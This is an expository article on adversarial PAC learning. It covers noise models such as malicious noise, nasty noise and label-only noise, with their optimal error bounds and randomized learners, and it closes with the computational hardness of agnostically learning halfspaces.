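# Adversarial PAC learning and its relation to statistical queries and differential privacy

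## Learning from examples and the ways they can be corrupted

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning a rule from random labelled examples. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and a year later he asked what happens when an adversary can tamper with some of the examples. Adversarial PAC learning is the theory that grew out of that question. It is closely related to two restricted kinds of learning. A statistical query learner works only from approximate averages over the examples, without seeing any of them individually. Differentially private learning allows access to individual examples but requires that changing any one of them barely alter the probabilities of the learner's outputs.

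### A threshold on a line

Suppose a machine part fails at or above an unknown temperature t, with temperatures rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The true rule labels a temperature x as 1 if x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. The learner gets n past records, each a temperature with its label, and has to work out the rule. The set of candidate rules, here all possible thresholds, is the concept class. The temperatures come independently from a probability distribution D, which the learner does not know. The learner outputs a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new temperature drawn from D.

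No learner can be perfect at this. A finite sample leaves a gap between the highest temperature labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1, and an unlucky sample leaves a wide gap. The definition therefore makes two allowances, one for a small error and one for bad luck. In the standard form, which Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, also use, a learner must do the following for every rule in the class and every distribution D: with probability at least 1 − β, it outputs a hypothesis whose error is at most α. (Many papers write ε and δ for these two numbers, letters that the privacy literature uses for something else.)

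The number of examples needed to learn a threshold is easy to find. The learner outputs the lowest temperature labeled 1. This guess can only be too high, and its error is the probability that D gives to the interval between t and the guess. If any of the n examples falls in the interval just above t that has probability α, the guess does too, and the error is at most α. The probability that all n examples miss this interval is (1 − α)^n, which is at most e^(−αn), so ln(1/β)/α examples are enough to bring it down to β. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, that is 93 examples. Halving α about doubles the number, to 185, while β must be made a hundred times smaller to have the same effect.

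The count holds for every D, so the guarantee is distribution-free. In fixed-distribution learning, the learner only has to succeed for a single distribution, which it knows. It can sometimes use that knowledge to consider far fewer rules. For example, if temperatures are uniform between 0 and 1, every possible rule is within 0.05 of one of the eleven thresholds 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, so the learner only needs to consider those eleven. No such grid works for an unknown distribution, because all the temperatures might fall between two neighbouring grid points.

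Thresholds are a very simple class, and richer classes need more data. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way, and v is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have v = 1 because a single temperature can get either label, but no threshold gives 1 to a lower temperature and 0 to a higher one. Intervals, which label everything between two endpoints with 1, have v = 2 because they can label two points in every possible way, but they cannot give 1 to the outer two of three points and 0 to the middle one.

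The most natural learner for any class is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which outputs a rule from the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. On clean data the fewest is zero. ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension from a number of examples of order

(v + log(1/β))/α,

up to a factor logarithmic in 1/α on the first term. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, showed that a suitable learner can do without the logarithmic factor.

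No learner can improve on the remaining expression by more than a constant factor. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a short proof for non-quantum learners. The proof takes v inputs that the class shatters, assigns one of them probability 1 − 4α, and divides the remaining 4α equally among the other v − 1, the rare inputs. Because the class shatters these inputs, the label of one rare input reveals nothing about the label of another. The published proof then counts bits of information; the simpler version below counts inputs instead. A learner can only guess on unseen rare inputs, and it gets about half of them wrong. To keep its error at or below α, it can be wrong on at most a quarter of the rare inputs, so it must have seen about half of them. Only a fraction 4α of the examples are rare inputs, so it needs at least (v − 1)/(8α) examples. With v = 101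 and α = 0.05, that is 250 examples.

All this assumes that some rule in the class fits the labels exactly. Agnostic learning drops that assumption, and the learner aims for an error rate within α of the best rule in the class. This takes a sample of order (v + log(1/β))/α². Telling a rule that errs 30% of the time from one that errs 35% of the time means estimating frequencies to within a few points, and the number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. Ben-David and Urner proved in 2014 that the 1/α² remains even if every input has one fixed label, for classes in which two rules can differ on infinitely many inputs, as two thresholds do. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result.

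### Enough examples and enough time

A sample can contain all the information a learner needs and still be useless in practice, because extracting the information takes too long. So how many examples suffice to learn a class is a separate question from whether an algorithm can find a good hypothesis in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of bits d in an input, of 1/α and of the other parameters.

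Learning a threshold takes little computation. The learner sorts the sample and tries the n + 1 places where a cut could go, which also works with noisy labels. Monotone conjunctions are more instructive. Here an input is a list of d yes-or-no features, and a rule has the form "features 2, 5 and 9 are all present". There are 2^d such rules. A rule with error above α agrees with all n clean examples with probability at most e^(−αn), and summing over all the rules shows that (d ln 2 + ln(1/β))/α examples are enough. For d = 100, with α and β as before, that is 1,479 examples. Computation is also easy when the data are clean. The learner starts with all d features in the rule and, in one pass through the sample, removes any feature that is missing from an example labelled 1.

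A single false label can make this procedure fail, because an example wrongly labelled 1 causes it to remove features that belong in the rule. The obvious fix is to search for the conjunction with the fewest mistakes, but there are about 10^30 candidates, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents this search as the standard example of computationally hard ERM.

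Blanc and colleagues point out that a learner with unlimited time can learn any class of finite VC dimension to an error of order η, even when an adversary has corrupted a fraction η of the data in the worst ways that the PAC literature usually considers. The learner uses brute-force search to find the rule that agrees best with the sample. The kind of corruption can still affect the constant in front of η, but most other differences between kinds of corruption concern what a learner can do in polynomial time.

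### What the adversary may do

Corruption by pure chance does surprisingly little harm to ERM, computation aside. Under random classification noise, a coin flips each label with the same probability η, which is below 1/2. Consider a rule whose true error is r. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label intact, which has probability (1 − η)r, or if the rule is right and the label flipped, which has probability η(1 − r). The two add up to

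η + (1 − 2η)r.

A more accurate rule therefore still disagrees with fewer labels. With η = 0.2, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with error 0.05 disagrees with 23%. The noise shrinks the gap from five percentage points to three, so the learner needs more data to detect it. For a class of N rules, Diochnos derives a sufficient sample size of 2 ln(2N/β)/(α²(1 − 2η)²). For the hundred-feature conjunctions, this gives about 166,000 examples, compared with 1,479 without noise. The learner needs to know only an upper bound on η that is below 1/2.

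Now suppose an adversary chooses which labels to falsify. Temperatures are uniform, the true threshold is 0.5, and the sample has 1,000 records, of which 100 lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The adversary changes the labels of the 51 highest of these from 1 to 0. The true threshold now makes 51 mistakes on the sample, a threshold at 0.6 makes 49, and every other threshold makes more than 49. ERM therefore returns 0.6, which has an error of 0.10, even though the adversary changed only about 5% of the labels. Random flips at the same rate would have changed about five of those 100 labels and left ERM close to 0.5.

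The damage comes from the adversary's choice of where to corrupt the data. Diochnos makes the same point with a model that removes this choice. Chance picks the examples, and the adversary decides only whether to flip each label it is offered. For ERM over a finite class that contains the true rule, this is no worse than random noise, because every label the adversary leaves alone either widens the true rule's lead over a bad rule or does not affect it.

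Most adversaries can be described by what they may change, how much they may change, and what they see before they act. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, express the first two by assigning a weight to every possible change of one example into another and requiring that the average weight over the sample be at most 1. If every change has weight 1/η, the adversary can alter up to a fraction η of the examples. An infinite weight forbids a change, so an adversary who may alter only labels is one for whom every change to an input has infinite weight. The third distinguishes an oblivious adversary, who corrupts the distribution before the sample is drawn, from an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample first.

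| Model | What may change | How much | What the adversary sees first | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Labels | Each label with probability η < 1/2 | Nothing; there is only chance | A coin decides, example by example, whether to flip the label |
| Agnostic noise | Labels | A fraction η of the distribution | The distribution, not the sample | Labels follow any pattern that differs from some rule in the class with probability at most η |
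| Malicious noise | Whole examples | Each example with probability η; chance picks which | Earlier examples, not later ones | Whenever the coin comes up heads, the adversary may put anything in place of the example |
| Nasty noise | Whole examples | About ηn examples; the adversary picks which | The entire clean sample | The adversary replaces the examples of its choice with anything |
| Additive contamination | Nothing already there; new examples come in | A fraction η of the final sample | The distribution only (oblivious version) or the entire clean sample (adaptive version) | The adversary mixes its own examples in with clean ones |

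The agnostic row describes an adversary even though agnostic learning assumes nothing about the labels. Whatever the labels are, the best rule in the class disagrees with them at some rate η, and one can treat that rule as the truth and the disagreements as the work of an adversary who changed a fraction η of the labels.

Malicious and nasty noise look alike in the table, but a nasty adversary can also choose which examples to delete. Blanc and colleagues describe its attack as two steps, first removing ηn examples of its choice and then adding ηn of its own. A malicious adversary cannot choose which examples disappear, so in effect it only adds. Deletion alone can hurt a learner. If an adversary removes every record between 0.50 and 0.55 from the temperature data, no learner can tell where in that gap the threshold lies. Statisticians study such deletion as subtractive contamination. Blanc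 and colleagues found that how much the power to delete helps an adversary against polynomial-time learners depends on whether learning is distribution-free or for a fixed distribution.

Additive contamination formally models data injection, where an attacker can add records to a training set but cannot change or remove the ones already in it. Terminology for such attacks varies. Diochnos reserves the word "noise" for models in which chance selects the examples, and classes nasty noise as data poisoning because the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, within a budget. Most theoretical work uses "noise" for both.

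In all these models, the adversary acts only on the training data. The learner's error is still the probability of a mistake on a fresh, clean example from D. Attacks that alter a trained model's inputs to cause mistakes are a different subject with its own theory.

Statistical query learners and differentially private learners are natural candidates for resisting corruption, because both limit the influence of any single example. Replacing one of n examples shifts the average of a function with values between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n, and replacing one record barely changes what a private learner is likely to output. But an adversary with η = 0.05 controls 500 examples in a sample of 10,000. Replacing all 500 shifts the average by at most 0.05, which a statistical query learner can tolerate if it is designed for answers with that much error. A private learner's guarantee weakens with each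 additional record changed, and may be very weak after 500 changes.

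## The error that malicious noise forces on every learner

In Valiant's 1985 malicious noise model, the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution D and the current state of the learning algorithm. Valiant found an algorithm that learns conjunctions under such noise, but only when the noise rate η is very small. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (conference version 1988, journal version 1993), Kearns and Li quote his suggestion that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates" and make it precise. For almost any concept class, a learner facing malicious noise at rate η cannot avoid an error of about η, however many examples it has and however long it computes.

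### Two rules that no learner can tell apart

The proof requires two rules that disagree on one input, x*, and agree on another. In the temperature example, the thresholds 0.5 and 0.6 are two such rules. Both label a temperature of 0.2 as 0, but only the threshold at 0.5 labels x* = 0.55 as 1. Let D produce x* with probability η/(1 − η) and 0.2 otherwise.

A clean example arrives with probability 1 − η, so x* appears with its true label with probability

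(1 − η) · η/(1 − η) = η.

The adversary supplies each example with probability η, and it always supplies x* with the false label. The two labels of x* therefore appear equally often, and the learner sees the same mixture whichever threshold is true. With η = 0.10, x* has probability 1/9. Of 1,000 examples, about 800 have temperature 0.2 and label 0, about 100 are x* with label 1, and about 100 are x* with label 0.

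A deterministic hypothesis must give x* a single label, which is wrong under one of the two thresholds. The error is then 1/9. Since the data have the same distribution under both thresholds, any learner makes this error with probability at least 1/2 for one of them, however many examples it sees. Random classification noise, by contrast, would leave the true label of x* in the majority.

The adversary in this proof ignores the earlier examples and the learner's state and supplies the same false example every time, so an oblivious adversary could force the same error.

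Solving α = η/(1 − η) for η turns the bound round: a learner that must keep its error below α can tolerate only noise rates below

α/(1 + α).

For α = 0.05 the limit is 4.8%, and for α = 0.01 it is 0.99%. Kearns and Li prove the theorem in this form. Their learner draws positive examples (label 1) and negative examples (label 0) from separate sources, so their construction applies the same idea with two disputed inputs instead of one.

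A learner that uses only positive examples tolerates much less malicious noise. Suppose inputs have 100 features and the possible rules are "feature j is present", one for each j. If rule j is true, then among the hundred inputs that each lack exactly one feature, the one lacking feature j is negative and the other 99 are positive. Suppose also that, among the positive examples, those 99 inputs equally share a probability of α and the input with every feature has the rest. The adversary inserts the negative input, marked as positive, as often as each of the 99 appears, so the learner cannot tell which of the hundred to reject. This takes a noise rate of only about α/99, or about one example in 2,000 when α = 0.05. Valiant's algorithm for conjunctions used only positive examples and tolerated a rate of order α/d, so Kearns and Li concluded that no algorithm of that kind can improve on it by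 more than a constant factor.

### Why ERM reaches the bound

With unlimited computing time, ERM achieves an error of η/(1 − η). Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are false, so η = 0.1. The true rule agrees with every clean example, so it makes at most 100 mistakes on the sample. ERM returns a rule with the fewest mistakes, so that rule also makes at most 100. In the worst case, all of them fall on the 900 clean examples, and the error on those examples is 100/900, or about 0.111, which equals η/(1 − η).

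The examples that stay clean are chosen at random, so they are an ordinary random sample from D. If the sample is large compared with the VC dimension v, then all rules in the class simultaneously have error rates on the clean examples close to their true errors. Up to a constant factor, (v + log(1/β))/α² examples are enough to bring the error of ERM to within α of η/(1 − η). Finite VC dimension is therefore enough for learning to an error of order η.

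If the noise rate is a few times lower than the limit, the learner doesn't have to find the rule with the fewest disagreements. Kearns and Li assume η is below α/4. On average, a rule with error α or more disagrees with at least 3α/4 of the examples, even if it agrees with every false one. The true rule disagrees with at most α/4 on average, so any rule that disagrees with fewer than α/2 of a large sample is good enough. For a class of N rules, their proof requires (24/α) · ln(2N/β) examples of each label. For the hundred-feature conjunctions, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, that is about 36,000 positive and 36,000 negative examples.

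The search is easy for some classes, such as symmetric functions, whose labels depend only on how many of the d features are present. A learner can group the examples by that number and give each group its majority label. Kearns and Li proved that this procedure tolerates malicious noise up to a rate of α/8, which is within a constant factor of the limit for any algorithm. Nobody had a comparable procedure for conjunctions, so Kearns and Li looked for a general method that would tolerate at least some malicious noise.

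### Making an efficient learner tolerate noise

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm learns a class from m clean examples. If η is far below 1/m, a sample of m examples probably contains no false ones, and the algorithm works unchanged. Kearns and Li improved the tolerable rate to order (log m)/m by running the algorithm on many fresh samples, so that at least one would probably contain no false examples.

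Suppose m = 1,000 and η = (ln m)/m, which is about 0.0069. A sample then contains seven false examples on average, but it contains none with probability (1 − η)^m, or about 1 in 1,000. The adversary cannot lower this probability, because the examples it controls are chosen at random. The proof allows the underlying algorithm to fail half the time even on a clean sample. So about one run in 2,000 succeeds, and the chance that 12,000 runs all fail is roughly 0.3%.

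To find the good hypothesis among the 12,000, the learner tests them all on a further set of examples and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. The test examples are noisy too, but this does not matter for η up to α/8. The underlying algorithm aims for an error of α/8, so a successful run gives a hypothesis that disagrees with at most about α/4 of the test examples, while a hypothesis with error α or more disagrees with over 3α/4 of them. The procedure runs in polynomial time, but in this example it uses about 12 million examples to raise the noise tolerance by a factor of seven. Blanc and colleagues showed that in distribution-free learning the same gain carries over to nasty noise.

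The number m grows with the VC dimension, so the tolerated rate falls as the class gets richer. At best the conversion gives a rate of order (α/v) · ln(v/α). For the hundred-feature conjunctions with α = 0.05, that expression is 0.0038, while the limit α/(1 + α) is 0.048. Kearns and Li narrowed the gap for conjunctions that mention few features, with an algorithm whose tolerance depends mainly on the number of features mentioned instead of on d. They also gave a reason to expect some gap to remain. A polynomial-time learner that outputs conjunctions and comes close to the optimal rate would yield a better approximation algorithm for set cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with given sets of the lowest total weight. The greedy method was the best algorithm known for that problem at the time.

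### Twice the error when the adversary picks the examples

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (2002). They proved that no learner with a deterministic hypothesis can achieve an error below 2η against it, as Blanc recounts in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026).

The construction again uses two rules that differ only on x*, but D now gives x* a probability of 2η. With η = 0.10, about 200 of 1,000 clean examples contain x*, all with the true label. The adversary flips 100 of these labels, so half the copies of x* have each label, whichever rule is true. Any deterministic hypothesis is wrong on x* under one of the rules, where its error is 0.20, compared with 0.111 for malicious noise. A malicious adversary cannot choose which true copies of x* to change, so it can only balance the labels of a rarer input.

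ERM matches this bound as well. The rule it outputs makes at most ηn mistakes on the corrupted sample, because the true rule makes no more than that. On the original clean sample, it may also be wrong on the ηn examples that the adversary replaced, so it makes at most 2ηn mistakes there.

The adversary in the lower bound changed only labels, so 2η is also the limit for label-only noise, in both its agnostic and its nasty version. This limit is on error measured against the true rule. It is consistent with the usual guarantee for agnostic learning, in which ERM gets within α of the best error rate in the class, here about η, because in that guarantee error is measured against the noisy labels.

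### What a random answer gains

All these lower bounds assume that the learner must give x* a single fixed label. A randomized hypothesis can instead answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is wrong on x* half the time under either rule. Its error is half the probability of x*, which for η = 0.10 is 0.056 under malicious noise and 0.10 under label-only noise. No hypothesis can do better on these examples, because favoring either label raises the error under one of the rules. Blanc compares such a hypothesis to a weather forecast, since a probability of rain tells people more than a plain yes or no.

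Flipping a fair coin handles a single disputed input, but reaching the halved error for every class and every distribution is much harder. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that ½ · η/(1 − η) is a lower bound under malicious noise and that a learner can approach it with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, essentially by memorizing labels. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension v, they could only get down to 6/7 of the deterministic error, or 0.095 for η = 0.10, and even that learner had to solve a difficult combinatorial problem. They asked whether a reasonable sample would suffice for the factor 1/2, and Blanc showed in April 2026 that it would. His learner comes within α of ½ · η/(1 − η) using on the order of v/α² examples.

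Blanc's construction is easiest to follow with labels 1 and −1. The learner looks for a predictor h that gives each input a number between −1 and 1, and it then answers 1 with probability (1 + h(x))/2. For each rule c in the class, Blanc defines a loss, the average over the sample of

c(x)y · (2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y.

If c agrees with the label y, this expression is four times the probability that the predictor gets the label wrong. If c disagrees with y, the expression is −2, whatever the predictor does. So the loss for c is at most zero exactly when the predictor's expected number of mistakes on examples where c agrees with the label is at most half the number of examples where c disagrees.

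We can apply this to the true rule when 100 of 1,000 examples are false. At most 100 examples contradict the true rule, and all 900 clean examples fit it. The predictor therefore makes at most 50 mistakes on the clean examples on average, an error rate of at most about 0.056 (50/900). ERM's guarantee allowed 100 mistakes. The learner does not know which rule is true, so it needs a predictor whose loss is at most zero for every rule in the class at once.

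Blanc shows that such a predictor exists by using the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games between two players with opposite interests. Here, one player chooses a predictor h and the other chooses a rule that makes the loss large. Because the loss is linear in h, the order in which the players commit does not matter, provided both may randomize. So it is enough to find, for any given weights on the rules, a predictor whose weighted average loss is at most zero. This is far easier because the predictor can depend on the weights.

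For an input x, let t be the weighted average of c(x) over the rules. The average loss on an example with label 1 is 2t − (1 + t)h(x), and with label −1 it is (1 − t)h(x) − 2t. Both are at most zero if

2t/(1 + t) ≤ h(x) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

Suppose rules with 60% of the weight vote for label 1. Then t = 0.2, and h(x) must lie between 0.33 and 0.5, so the predictor must answer 1 with a probability between 67% and 75%. That is more often than if it followed one rule drawn at random according to the weights, which would give 60%, but less often than if it always followed the majority.

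Majority votes among a few randomly drawn rules do this. Blanc's predictor takes the majority of seven rules with probability 16/19 and otherwise follows a single rule. In the example, this gives 69%. Near an even split, the two limits require h(x) to grow exactly twice as fast as t, and votes among five or fewer rules grow too slowly. Because each vote uses at most seven rules, the VC dimension of these majorities is at most a constant times v, so the sample size stays proportional to v.

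### Why the hypothesis must leave the class

For deterministic hypotheses, ERM is optimal and always returns a rule from the class. Blanc proves that the obvious counterpart for randomized hypotheses, a mixture of rules from the class, cannot reach the optimal error under any of these kinds of noise, even for a class of VC dimension 1 and with unlimited data.

A small example of the difficulty has ten equally likely inputs and ten rules, each of which labels a different input 1 and the other nine 0. With η = 0.10, an adversary can change the true rule's only 1 to a 0, so that every label in the sample is 0. The hypothesis that always answers 0 has an error of 0.10 whichever rule is true. A wrong rule from the class differs from the true one on two inputs, so its error is 0.20. Averaged over the ten possible true rules, a mixture picks the right rule one time in ten, so its average error is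 0.18. The always-0 hypothesis is neither in the class nor a mixture of its rules, but it is the majority vote of any three of them.

Malicious noise causes the same problem. Suppose D gives probability 0 to the input that the true rule labels 1, and the adversary supplies that input with label 0. The sample looks the same as before. Always answering 0 now has no error, while the average error of a mixture is 0.10, above the optimal 0.056.

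### Deletion, known distributions and computing time

The learner that Blanc designed for malicious noise also works against nasty noise, with an error of 3η/2. With 100 of 1,000 examples replaced, the predictor makes at most 50 mistakes on average on the 900 that remain, as before. It may also be wrong on all 100 clean examples that the adversary removed, for a total of up to 150 mistakes on average on the original sample, an error rate of 0.15. Blanc proves that no distribution-free learner can improve on 3η/2, even with unlimited data. The best previous lower bound for randomized hypotheses was η.

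A learner that knows D can get its error down to η because it can detect when the inputs don't match D. If 25% of the sample lies in a region that has probability 15% under D, the adversary must have placed about a tenth of the sample there. Blanc combines this evidence with the labels. For a candidate rule c and a region F, he takes the fraction of examples that contradict c or lie in F and subtracts the probability of F under D. The largest value over a suitable family of regions estimates how much of the sample the adversary must have changed if c is the true rule. A second minimax argument gives a single hypothesis whose error against every c is at most the estimate for c. With high probability, the estimate for the true rule is at most η + α, so the hypothesis's error is too. The learner can use a clean sample of unlabelled inputs instead of a full description of D.

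Under label-only noise, a learner can achieve error η without knowing D by choosing a predictor h that meets a different condition. For every rule c, the average of c(x)h(x) must be at least the average of c(x)y. The true rule agrees with a fraction 1 − η of the labels, so its average of c(x)y is 1 − 2η. Its average of c(x)h(x) is therefore at least 1 − 2η, which means that h disagrees with the true rule with probability at most η. The condition is closely related to multiaccuracy, a criterion from algorithmic fairness research under which no rule in a given class reveals a systematic bias in the predictions.

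Among learners with deterministic hypotheses, ERM was optimal against all of these adversaries. When hypotheses can be randomized, Blanc proves that no single algorithm is optimal for both malicious and label-only noise. His malicious-noise learner still has an error of at most 3η/2 under label-only noise, which is lower than the deterministic 2η. If no single input has substantial probability, the learner can toss the coin for every input in advance and keep the resulting labels, so that using the hypothesis requires no randomness and the error is nearly the same.

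Computing time remains an obstacle. Blanc's malicious-noise learner starts with one rule, then repeatedly searches for the rule with the largest loss and shifts some weight to it. After on the order of 1/α rounds, no rule has a loss much above zero. Each search is an ERM problem, so the learner is fast only for classes in which ERM on noisy data is fast, and ERM is not known to be fast for the hundred-feature conjunctions. For nasty noise under a known distribution, Blanc leaves open whether a polynomial number of ERM searches would suffice.

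The table below lists the optimal errors, which the learners approach to within α. The last two columns describe Blanc's randomized learners and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Noise | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomized hypothesis | The two errors at η = 0.10 | Examples | ERM searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 0.111 and 0.056 | v/α² | 1/α |
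| Nasty, distribution-free | 2η | 3η/2 | 0.20 and 0.15 | v/α² | 1/α |
| Nasty, fixed distribution | 2η | η | 0.20 and 0.10 | v/α² | No efficient method known |
| Label-only, agnostic or nasty | 2η | η | 0.20 and 0.10 | v/α⁴ | 1/α² |

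## Agnostic learning and its computational cost

Malicious and nasty noise both presuppose a true rule in the concept class. Haussler in 1992, and Kearns, Schapire and Sellie in 1994, developed a model without one. In their agnostic model, examples (x, y) come from an arbitrary distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, and every rule c in the class disagrees with the label at some rate. The lowest of these rates is

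opt = min over c of Pr[c(x) ≠ y].

With probability at least 1 − β, the learner must output a hypothesis h for which Pr[h(x) ≠ y] is at most opt + α. A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the class, while an improper learner may output any hypothesis it can evaluate quickly.

### Two measures of error

The agnostic goal is defined by disagreements with the labels the learner receives, which may be false. Diochnos calls the rate of these disagreements the disagreement rate and keeps the word "risk" for the error against the original rule. The two can differ widely. In the earlier temperature example, the true threshold was 0.5 and an adversary changed the labels of the 51 highest of the 100 records between 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the whole distribution follows that pattern. The threshold at 0.6 then disagrees with 4.9% of the labels and the true threshold with 5.1%, so opt is 0.049.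 A learner that outputs 0.6 meets the agnostic goal perfectly but mislabels 10% of new temperatures under the original rule.

If the adversary changed a fraction η of the labels, then opt is at most η. A hypothesis with error opt + α against the labels can therefore have error up to 2η + α against the true rule, which is consistent with the 2η limit for deterministic hypotheses. The error against the labels can also exceed the error against the true rule, since under random classification noise even the true rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels.

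The disagreement rate is the only meaningful measure of error when no true rule exists. But if an adversary has falsified the labels, the relevant measure is the error against the original rule, and a learner can reach the agnostic goal even though the attack succeeds. In the rest of this section, agnostic guarantees refer to the disagreement rate.

The VC dimension v still determines which classes are learnable. For a fixed β, ERM needs about v/α² examples to come within α of opt.

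### Why halfspaces become hard

A halfspace is a rule given by a linear inequality. For example, a machine part might fail whenever three times its temperature plus twice its load is at least 4. With d measurements, the rule has d weights and a cut-off, and v = d + 1. For d = 100 and α = 0.05, v/α² is about 40,000, so the number of examples is not a major obstacle. The conjunctions in the earlier sections are also halfspaces. For instance, "features 2, 5 and 9 are all present" means that these three features, each 0 or 1, add up to at least 3.

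Halfspaces are easy to learn from clean data because each example gives one linear inequality on the unknown weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all. False labels can make the inequalities inconsistent. The learner must then look for weights that satisfy as many as possible, which is a much harder problem.

Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami, proved that even when some halfspace agrees with 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find one that agrees with 51%. The same holds if 99% is replaced by any constant below 100%, and 51% by any constant above 50%. Guruswami and Raghavendra's proof also works for inputs made of bits, while the other proof needs real-valued inputs. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) strengthened both results by showing that the task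 stays NP-hard even if a conjunction agrees with 99% of the examples. All three results assume only that P ≠ NP.

The proof by Feldman and colleagues encodes Label Cover, a constraint satisfaction problem, in the examples. Each variable has its own block of features, and a solution picks one feature from each block. The positive and negative examples come from two distributions whose first four moments match. If a halfspace spreads its weight over many features, the distribution of its weighted sum depends almost entirely on those moments, so it barely distinguishes positive from negative examples. A halfspace that does better must give a few features large weights, and those features provide a partial solution to the Label Cover problem.

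This argument applies only to learners that output a halfspace, so an improper learner could avoid it. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) explains that similar results for improper learners are unlikely soon because deriving them from standard complexity assumptions would require a major advance in complexity theory. Researchers therefore start from stronger assumptions about random instances of a problem.

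*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) starts from random K-XOR formulas. A K-XOR formula is a long list of constraints on N Boolean variables, each of which fixes the parity of K of them. If the constraints are random, even the best assignment satisfies only about half. Daniely assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish random formulas with about N^(c√K · log K) constraints, for some constant c, from formulas of the same length in which some assignment satisfies all but a small constant fraction of the constraints. Gaussian elimination finds an assignment that satisfies every constraint if one exists, but if even a few constraints are violated, the best known algorithms need about N^(K/2) constraints.

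An efficient agnostic learner for halfspaces would contradict this assumption. Daniely's method reduces recognizing random formulas to recognizing random labels. If the labels are random, any hypothesis is correct on about half of fresh examples. If some halfspace nearly fits the examples, a good learner would do noticeably better, so its accuracy would distinguish the two cases. Under the assumption, then, no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, can guarantee an error even 1/d^c below the 1/2 achieved by guessing, for any constant c. This holds even when opt is below an arbitrarily small constant, such as 0.1%.

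An assumption of this kind is less secure than P ≠ NP. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz based an earlier version of the method on a broader assumption, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted about a year later. The K-XOR assumption has more support, because several large families of algorithms provably fail on the K-XOR problem. For learners that use only statistical queries, Daniely proved a version of the hardness result that needs no unproven assumption.

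### L1 polynomial regression

These hardness results apply when the inputs can follow any distribution, including one built to be difficult. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, showed that much more is possible when the inputs are well behaved. Their algorithm, L1 polynomial regression, uses linear programming to find a polynomial p of degree at most k that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample, where each label y is 1 or −1. It then chooses the cut-off t between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest mistakes on the sample, and predicts 1 whenever p(x) is at least t.

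A cut-off t causes a mistake on x only if it falls between p(x) and y. A random t between −1 and 1 does so with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2, so the best t has a mistake rate of at most half the average distance between p(x) and y. Let c be the best halfspace, and suppose that some polynomial of degree k is within α of c on average. The distance between c(x) and y is 2 when c is wrong and 0 when it is right, so it averages 2opt. The polynomial is therefore within 2opt + α of the labels on average, and p is at least as close because the regression minimizes this distance. The mistake rate on the sample is at most half this distance, or opt + α/2. With opt = 0.05 and α = 0.04, for example, it is at most 0.07. A large enough sample keeps the error on new examples below opt + α.

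Ordinary least squares would give a weaker guarantee. Flipping one label changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2 but changes the square by 4|p(x)|, which can be large. Kalai and colleagues could prove only an error bound of 8opt + α for a least-squares method with uniform bits as inputs, which is 0.40 + α when opt is 0.05.

The running time depends on the degree k. For inputs distributed uniformly over d-bit strings or the surface of a d-dimensional sphere, a degree of order 1/α⁴ is enough, and the algorithm takes time d^(O(1/α⁴)). This is polynomial in d for every fixed α, but it grows very fast as α shrinks. With 100 bits, a polynomial of degree 4 has about four million coefficients, and one of degree 10 has about 19 trillion. At α = 0.1 the expression 1/α⁴ is 10,000, so for d = 100 the bound is no better than brute force.

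The method also works for every log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm), such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a convex region. The running time is again polynomial in d for fixed α, though the proof gives no explicit exponent. For conjunctions, the method needs no assumption about the inputs, because a polynomial of degree about √d closely approximates any conjunction on every input. The learner then runs in time roughly 2^√d, compared with 2^d for trying every rule.

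A much faster algorithm for reaching opt + α looks unlikely. Kalai and colleagues showed that such an algorithm for uniformly random bits would speed up the learning of parity functions from noisy labels. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives cryptographic evidence that, with Gaussian inputs, no polynomial-time learner can reach opt + α for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin if α shrinks as slowly as 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c), for any c > 0. The proof assumes that even sub-exponential algorithms cannot solve Learning With Errors, the problem of solving linear equations with small errors modulo an integer. A 2023 result had covered only halfspaces in general position.

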